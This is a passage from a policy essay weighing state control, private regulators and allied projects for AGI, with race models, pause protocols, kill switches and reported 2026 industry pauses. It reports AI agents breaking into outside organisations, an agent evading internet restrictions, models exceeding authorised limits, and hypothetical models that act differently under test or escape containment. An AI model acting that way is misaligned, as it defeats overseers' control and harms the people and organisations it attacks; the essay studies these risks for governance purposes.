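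None of these models would stop anyone from starting a competing project. The Soviet Union answered Intelsat with its own network, Intersputnik, and a shareholder-owned AGI company could expect a similar rival from China. Bostrom's case is therefore mostly practical. The companies, investors and law already exist, so his model could start at once.

### Power and misalignment

Having several developers might make a coup less likely without making any of their models better aligned. It could even raise the risk of misalignment, because each additional developer might build a system it cannot control. Bostrom writes in an appendix that competition is good for the usual reasons if AGI is an ordinary technology, but that close rivals are a problem if superintelligence might be misaligned, because they reduce the time the leader has for alignment work.

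He leaves open whether there should be one company or many. For readers who want only one, he suggests that the government could license a single company and let it buy its competitors. This would keep the dual veto but remove the independent rivals that Forethought relies on.

Hadshar and Davidson think competition could also improve safety. Rivals might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and "can tell the difference". That condition is hard to meet for alignment. A customer would notice if a coding assistant deleted her files, but not if a model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test, or if a model used inside the developer's own company had a dangerous fault. Competition therefore rewards reliability in daily use, which is only part of alignment.

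Forethought acknowledges that its verdict depends on how likely misalignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the estimate matters. Suppose a merger raised the risk of a permanent power grab from 5 to 10 percent but cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by a quarter. If the misalignment risk started at 8 percent, the merger would lower it by 2 percentage points, less than the 5 points it added to the risk of a power grab. If the misalignment risk started at 40 percent, the merger would lower it by 10 points and would look worthwhile.

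Forethought would dispute the assumption that a merger cuts misalignment risk by a quarter. It expects little reduction, partly because it thinks regulation could limit racing between Western companies. It acknowledges that it could be wrong about this, since it is hard to write good regulation for a poorly understood danger. If regulation can't limit racing, Forethought's argument about power could still be right, but a merger might be worth the danger.

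### Thierer's case against political control

Bostrom and Forethought both leave room for strict regulation, but Adam Thierer argues for a lighter approach in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies, and to reports that the Trump administration had discussed taking shares in them. He treats outright ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes as versions of the same mistake.

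Thierer calls markets a discovery process. Nobody knows in advance which products and business models will work, so many firms try different ones and drop those that fail. He argues that if the government owned stakes in AI companies, officials would start to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop. He would rather deal with the risks of AI through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

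His argument is about innovation in general, but it has some merit for alignment too. Researchers do not yet know which methods will keep very capable systems under control. Several laboratories trying different methods may learn more than one laboratory committed to an official method, particularly if its managers' careers depend on that method. His objection to equity stakes is also consistent with Kalash's warning about lenient regulation.

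But trial and error works only if people notice the errors and survive them. Air travel became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. A model with hidden faults may not fail visibly until it is too late to learn from the failure. Thierer's argument is therefore more convincing against letting officials choose companies and research methods than against requiring tests for specific dangers before anyone uses a model.

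### Private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball accepts that frontier developers need oversight but does not want a central agency to provide it. He expects such an agency to attract lobbying from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. These groups could ask for rules that protect their incomes, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review everything an AI system produces in their field. He also thinks Congress would underfund the agency. The bureau that enforces controls on chip exports is short of funds and uses outdated computers, even though both parties support its work.

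Ball proposes several competing private regulators. A government commission would license them after checking their technical ability and their independence from the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose a regulator or join none, and those that joined would face an annual audit. Certified developers would receive a safe harbour, meaning that victims could not sue them for harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, where victims do not sue the phone company.

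Under Ball's proposal, if a criminal used a certified model to steal from thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the developer's own model escaped from an internal test and stole the money itself, the victims could sue the developer even with certification. Ball deliberately keeps this liability, which gives developers a reason to prevent loss of control. That reason is weak for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

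The safe harbour therefore rewards developers for joining but not specifically for alignment work. A private regulator could still require it, and Ball includes alignment and control research among the safeguards that oversight should encourage.

Developers that can choose their regulator might all choose the most lenient one. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all of that regulator's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company would avoid a lax regulator, because another client's accident could end its protection too. But if most of the industry had the same regulator, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball suggests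 limits on hiring from the industry and rules on divestment, which would help with conflicts of interest but not with the pressure to keep clients.

### What California kept

A California bill, SB 813, proposed a version of this idea. The version of 26 March 2025 would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This went further than Ball's plan, which covered only misuse by customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses that others caused. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, though he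 said the views were his own.

Legislators then weakened the protection. By May 2025, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law, AB 1405, that will ban unregistered AI auditors starting in 2029. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA, the software industry's trade association, called the scheme premature, even though amendments had made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier. Under the new law, whether a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.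 The exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

California kept the voluntary audits but removed most of the reward meant to encourage developers to have them. Developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some deadlines and study stronger measures, including verifiers stationed inside the leading laboratories and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

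## The view that design matters more than ownership

Forethought doubts that merging AGI projects into one would be wise, but its practical advice is to improve whichever arrangement comes about. A single project could be anything from an unchecked monopoly run by a few well-connected people to an accountable body with real limits on its power. Several companies could face anything from rules that waste safety researchers' time to rules that reliably prevent disasters. Forethought thinks these differences matter much more than the number of projects, and that it is easier to identify the better version of each arrangement than to decide which arrangement is better.

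This reasoning works only if people can choose a good design and the design then lasts. If state projects tended to drift towards the bad versions, ownership would matter a great deal. But Forethought also points out that both arrangements depend on a competent government, which has to either run the project or regulate the companies. A country that cannot regulate its AI companies should probably not expect to solve the problem by taking them over.

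### Seven features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make an AGI project less dangerous if the American government took direct control of all AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she does not say how many interviews there were. Nobody has tried the proposals on an AGI project.

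She announces four priorities but describes only three. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, for example by checking whether methods that reduce deception still work as models get larger. It should keep the option of abandoning rapid development if the evidence is unfavorable. Its leaders should plan from the start what they will do if they succeed, including how to use their advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

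The seven safety features are more concrete.

| Feature | Failure it should prevent | Who would enforce it in a state project | Could a law impose it on private developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Leaders hear of a dangerous capability too late, or staff keep quiet about it | The internal audit team, backed by whistleblower law | Yes; some states already require reports |
| Pause protocols | Training continues after someone has noticed a danger | Any staff member at first, then the board; the President could also order a halt | Yes, as a condition of a licence |
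| Board oversight | The people building a system also decide whether it is safe | Congress, by giving the board legal power | Partly; a regulator could hold the same veto from outside |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Managers overlook faults or play down the danger | A special inspector general and a separate risk team | Yes, through compulsory audits or evaluators stationed in the company |
| Geopolitics division | Leaders wrongly believe a rival is close, or have no plan for a crisis | An office in the Defense Department, separate from the developers | No; the government would do this itself |
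| Verification project | Two countries want to slow down but cannot check on each other | A Department of Energy laboratory | No, though chip makers would have to help |
| Automated research plan | AI systems speed up research beyond what people can review | The board | Yes, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance |

Most of the features could therefore apply to companies, and the government would have to provide the others under either arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government might make companies comply. At first, companies would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Eventually they might need permission to start training. If a company refused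 to comply, the government could stop it from accumulating the enormous number of advanced chips that training a frontier model requires.

The board Hastings-Woodhouse wants, made up of experts who rule only on technical safety, is harder to transfer. Senator Sanders's planned bill would give the government voting shares and equal representation on the boards of the biggest AI companies, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. But the government's directors would not necessarily be AI experts, and they would vote on everything the company did.

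### How the features would work

Suppose an engineer notices that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. Under the pause protocol, she would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the training run at once. He would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it could talk him out of stopping the run. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the internal audit and risk teams, who would take a credible threat to the board within several more hours for a final decision. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker who sees a problem pull a cord to stop the production line. An insider could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses would need senior approval.

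Technical teams would also have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the American government created in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

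Staff who thought managers were ignoring a danger could use a dissent channel modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command would have to resolve the dispute, and the employee could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

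The most demanding rule would require the technical team to present a safety case at four checkpoints: before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but there is no established method for doing so, and nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, delaying AGI. A government that had set up the project to beat China might find this very hard to accept.

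Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much the project's own AI models can speed up its research. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

She would separate the analysts who track China's progress from the people building AGI, who could exaggerate that progress to gain support for faster development. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. The same analysts would plan for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen model weights and an attempted coup inside the project.

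The reports, pauses and research plan all depend on the board, so a weak board would undermine most of the other features. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Its members must be respected experts, but they can only make recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules, but the law does not require its commissioners to be experts. The AGI board would have both expert members and binding powers. Finding members might be difficult, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

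### Sharing control with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies build frontier AI together. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allies share the costs. He ranks this partnership, a private project and a national project on seven properties, where 1 is the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
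|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot easily steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: nobody deploys a system before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: there is little harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it is unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
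| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and he says the field has no consensus. They also don't show how far apart the options are. If an allied partnership were nearly impossible to set up, its five first places would matter little. The private and national projects each total 16, so neither ranks higher overall unless some properties matter more than others.

For alignment, Belfield's rankings on safety and racing count against different kinds of project. He ranks companies last on safety because competition and limited cash push them to release systems quickly, and because others would bear part of the harm from an accident. But he ranks a national project last on racing, because other countries might see it as a threat and speed up their own work.

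He thinks a partnership would be safer partly because it would include several decision-makers. Yet he expects the American government to make the final decisions and only to notify or consult its partners. Those partners could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so a threat to leave would be serious while the project still needed new hardware. It would be less serious once the project had AGI and enough chips to run it.

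Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes giving allies more formal power. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. They include when to deploy a model and how to limit the values its developers give it, so that it is not loyal to one country or person. Starting or pausing a training run is not listed as a major decision, although the project's general policy on safe development would need a two-thirds vote.

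MacAskill also proposes physical controls. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and its data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Each of these countries would hold part of the encrypted model weights. He admits that the United States might reject foreign kill switches, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

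He favours an international project only tentatively. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. If that happened, the elaborate design would be much less useful.

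### Would the rules bind a powerful project?

Hadshar and Davidson's main worry, that a project with huge power could ignore its checks, applies to all these designs. A close rival creates a different problem, because the overseers may decide to relax the rules. If the tests on a new model were ambiguous and intelligence officials reported that China was three months behind, the board might approve the next step without anyone breaking the law. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to prevent this by keeping strategy out of the board's remit, but she concedes that fear of falling behind could still affect how much risk its members accept. Companies face the same temptation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

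An independent board could resist some of this pressure, but it would need accurate information from the project and members willing to refuse a president who wanted to continue. They would also need to keep their jobs after refusing, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. Even a board whose members could not be dismissed would depend on the people who control the data centre to carry out a vote to stop a training run.

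Congress could provide some of that backing. It could write the board's powers into law, require reports from an inspector general and refuse to fund a project that broke the rules. This assumes that members of Congress know enough about a secret project to notice a problem, and that they are more cautious than the President. A frightened Congress might repeal the rules itself. Control over funding works only while the project needs public money, and a project that sold AGI services might not need it for long. Forethought suggests restricting a project's right to earn money, which would help keep the project dependent on Congress.

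Belfield proposes giving the partnership authority in stages. It would begin with one pilot model and build a larger data centre only if the pilot went well. Some companies would take part from the pilot onwards, and the remaining private and national projects would join later, as the partnership got priority access to the best chips. Agreements with adversaries would come last. On the trends he describes, governments would decide every one to two years whether to continue. These decisions would be useful if capabilities grew gradually, but if AI systems began improving their successors within months, the project could become too powerful to stop before the next decision.

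Forethought instead suggests permanently limiting a central project to safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training. Private companies would adapt and sell models nearly as good as the project's best. The project would then have fewer ways to turn its models into political or commercial power, but it would still have the strongest model and would need close monitoring.

Physical controls depend less on the project's willingness to obey. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, much like the shared keys in Bostrom's model. A president could ignore a hostile report more easily than he could get around these chips. But engineers would still have to build and test them, and the countries with keys would have to know when to withhold approval. The host government could also try to seize the keys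 or replace the chips. These controls would probably only delay a determined government, but the delay might give others enough time to respond.

Ownership matters here because it affects who is strong enough to enforce the rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that a government starts with far more hard power than a company, and can monitor the company or take it over by force. Nobody has the same power over a government project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. The same rule could therefore be easier to enforce against a company, as long as officials acted before the company became too strong.

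The same paper, however, argues that if the first AGI project might end up effectively governing the world, a government should lead it, preferably with democratic allies. Company boards were not designed to control political power, and an AGI built by a company might obey its chief executive. The paper states that its argument covers only this scenario and leaves out other considerations that matter.

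### A takeover in a hurry

A good design also takes time to set up, and a government might take control with little warning. Forethought expects that if a company were about to build AGI, its government would intervene and create a project "in haste", without involving other countries. Officials would then be trying to write safety rules while moving staff, securing model weights and deciding whether to let current training runs continue.

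The quickest legal route would also leave out some of the most important protections. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve enough computing power for the government that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. But if it worked, the President would have a project before Congress had given a board any legal power over it. The President could promise to create such a board later, but by then the project's leaders would have more influence and more reason to oppose it.

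Other features would take longer still. The Senate would have to confirm the board's members, and researchers would have to decide which capabilities should trigger a pause and how to test for them. Supporters of one kind of programmable chip control think a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work. RAND expects chip controls in general to take several years to develop and deploy. Until then, a hastily created project would have to rely on promises and whatever procedures the companies already had.

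The reason for the takeover would matter too. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, the journalist Kevin Roose worries that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. If a similar dispute led to a real takeover, the officials in charge would probably be trying to get a product, and could see a board with the power to delay it as an obstacle.

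State control might also arrive gradually, as Kalash expects, through ownership stakes, contracts and vetoes. This would leave more time to add protections, but no single event would force anyone to design them. The government could end up directing the work while nobody had the authority to stop it on safety grounds.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for gaining time in a crisis. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. A month would also be very little time to negotiate rules from scratch, though it might be enough to approve rules that already existed.

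Much of the preparation does not depend on who will own AGI. The government could fund tests for dangerous capabilities, develop ways to verify foreign pauses and strengthen whistleblower protection now. Forethought also recommends better security and methods for detecting secret loyalties. Congress could also pass a law that would automatically create an independent safety board, with members already confirmed, if the government took control of a frontier developer. A president could still try to evade such a law, but he would have to do so openly, at a time when the project might not yet be powerful enough to protect him.

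## Whether state control would reduce racing

Supporters of state control expect merging American projects to reduce the pressure to race, but China would still be a rival and might respond to the merger. The effect therefore depends on how much of the pressure comes from competition among American companies, and on how a merger would change the pressure from abroad.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its system has a 70 percent chance of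 working and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if any winner causes a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so skill matters more when µ is higher. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference between the weakest and the strongest possible team. If µ is 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference, so cutting corners decides the race less often.

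Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If there are five teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and no team knows how capable it or any other team is, they all face the same choice. They therefore pick the same safety level, and each wins one time in five. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. The value of winning equals the team's safety level, which is the chance that its system works, and losing is worth nothing at this level of enmity. The cut hurts the team only in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, because its system is then less likely to work. The gain outweighs this harm until safety has fallen to 20 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so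 they stop cutting at 50 percent.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity | Five teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 | 83% | 67% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 72% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity helps in every case, because teams take fewer risks to prevent an outcome that they mind less.

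Knowing about rivals can make a race less safe. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it keeps a safety level of 0.3, because if it kept more, the second team could drop most of its own precautions, overtake it and expect to gain. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could keep 0.6.

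The harm from knowing rivals' capabilities is clearest when skill matters a lot. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, five teams that know only their own capability have about a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, since a strong team sees no need to take risks. If they also know each other's capabilities, the chance rises to about 22 percent, because a strong team sometimes learns that another is just behind it. This complicates light regulation, which relies on disclosure. But companies could report their progress to a regulator in confidence, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

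The model gives some support to merging developers, since fewer teams means lower risk in most cases. But a national merger could change enmity as well as the number of teams. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer race with an enmity of 0.5, and all know each other's capabilities. The American government then merges the four companies, and the two remaining projects treat each other as national enemies, with an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster is 67 percent both before and after the merger.

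### What the model leaves out

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or enmity for real developers. In the model, disaster comes only from cutting corners, so a team that takes every precaution is perfectly safe, and a single project with no rivals carries no risk. Researchers on a real project could take every precaution they know of and still misunderstand their system.

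The teams choose their safety levels once, so no team can have a minor accident, stop for a month and start again more carefully. Enmity is also the same between every pair of teams, although an American company might mind losing to China much more than losing to another American company.

The most important omission for comparing state control with light regulation is a government that sets rules for teams it does not own. In the earlier example, five teams that know nothing each keep 20 percent of their safety. If a law made all of them keep 50 percent, every score would fall by the same amount and the same team would win. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 50 percent with five teams still competing. But if one of the five was Chinese and ignored the law, it would gain an advantage over the other four and win more often, with the lowest safety level. A government can therefore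 reduce racing at home without merging teams, but neither a law nor a merger deals with the foreign rival.

### The lead over China

Aschenbrenner argues that a merged project would be far enough ahead of China to slow down when it needed to. Forethought sets out the reasoning in more detail. The bigger a country's lead, the less it needs to race, so a country that speeds up early may be able to go more slowly later. Extra time is most needed between AI at about the human level and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because that is when AI could first threaten humanity's survival and when safety work is particularly valuable. A merger would let one project use all the American companies' chips, which should lengthen the lead.

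The project would probably lose some of that gain. It would be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent developers might mean fewer new ideas. China could merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It could also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The domestic race might not disappear completely, since teams inside one project can compete with each other.

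An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of China when it finds a fault that will take four months to repair. If it stops alone, the American rival overtakes it after a month. Suppose instead that the government had already merged the companies into one project. Pooling their chips added five months to the lead over China, and China's response removed three, so the project is eight months ahead. It can repair the fault and still lead by four months. But if China's response removed seven months, the project is only four months ahead, and the repair uses up its lead.

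The eight months help only if the project's leaders use them. If they allow one month for a four-month repair because they would rather stay further ahead, the merger has not made the system any safer. The government could also have gained the time without a merger. If a law made every American company stop for the same four months, the leader would still be two months ahead of China afterward. The merger provides a bigger margin in this example, but most of the benefit comes from having someone who can make all the companies wait.

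Forethought also worries that leaders who had justified a merger as a way to beat China would be less willing to pause, even if they had a comfortable lead. At least one official proposal already relies on this justification. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

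Forethought's best guess is that the race with China would probably intensify after a merger, but it says it could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to compete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's chip restrictions at the time, but if he is right, a merger might lengthen the American lead more than Forethought expects.

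The argument for using a merger to get ahead also assumes that China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that help them compete.

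China could be hiding its intentions, and Rendall and his co-authors limit their claim to its public behavior. They also think China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was. An openly declared American project would be fairly strong evidence of that, so it could lead China to start the rival effort that the project was meant to beat.

### The Manhattan trap

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to make other countries accept a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues also object that it would first have to reach superintelligence without China attacking. This danger is central to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a national race: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly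 to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make the race too dangerous to enter.

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop the American project before it finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of such an attack only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race against it. Hiding the project's progress would be very difficult, and the experts the Harrises consulted agreed. If China expected to win, it would have to be close behind, which would leave the Americans no spare time for safety.

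A lead long enough for four months of repairs might also be long enough to make China consider an attack, which is a serious problem for the lead argument. China would keep up if its spies could steal the project's work, but security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to use force. Moving the work to a few secure sites would also make it easier to destroy in one strike.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene in time, so nobody would be likely to gain a decisive advantage. A national race makes most sense if AI improves extremely quickly near the end, but researchers would then have very little time to check whether methods that controlled one system still worked on a much stronger one.

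Governments might not behave as the argument predicts. Rendall and his co-authors point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a threatening change in the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is fairly weak evidence, since players can start a war without suffering from it.

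The trap can also arise under private ownership. If China believed that superintelligence would be decisive, it might fear a private American system almost as much as a state-owned one, particularly since Washington could seize it. A national project would mainly remove any doubt about American intentions.

### When restraint is rational

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

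With these payoffs, a country does not need much trust in the other for holding back to be the better choice. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2 on average (20 percent of 10) and racing is worth 1.2 (20 percent of 2 plus 80 percent of 1). The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

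The result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, the country would race whatever the other did, and two such countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race even though both would be better off if neither did. Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and his co-authors quote, suggests a payoff closer to 12 than to 2. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a president who thinks this way has underestimated the dangers of winning. They may be right, but he would still decide based on the payoffs he believes in.

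Fear of a rival can also push a cautious government into racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5 percent, waiting would become the safer choice.

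They are optimistic about inspections because training a superintelligence would probably require enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms to make such systems possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run, so an agreement based on counting data centres might not last. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it.

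An agreement to hold back would also require each government to be able to stop its own developers, which a licensing law would allow.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in the policy that took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the race model, which keeps only as much safety as its lead allows.

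Both leading companies did pause some work later in the year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It also held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

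On 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It announced that it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and would also stop testing them and running them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

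These decisions are evidence against the strongest claim about racing, that competition prevents any company from stopping. OpenAI gave up time and a planned product while its competitors kept working. But it stopped after things had gone wrong, and it kept the right to decide when it was safe to continue. A rival with the same problem had no duty to stop.

Some people inside the industry asked for more than individual pauses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that companies needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's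 commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

The evaluators may improve scrutiny, but they do not slow anyone down unless they can stop something. Companies also kept introducing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. These decisions are weak evidence about whether the chief executives meant what they said, because a sincere executive might well have done the same. A company that slows down alone loses its place without slowing its rivals, so the decisions are better evidence that voluntary pacing is difficult.

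### What governments did in 2026

Only the government could have turned the chief executives' request into a rule for everyone, and Trump did not want one. He had insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, has said, "The risk of not being first is high." He may be right, but people who believe this will find it hard to approve a long pause, and under state control, he or officials like him would probably help make that decision.

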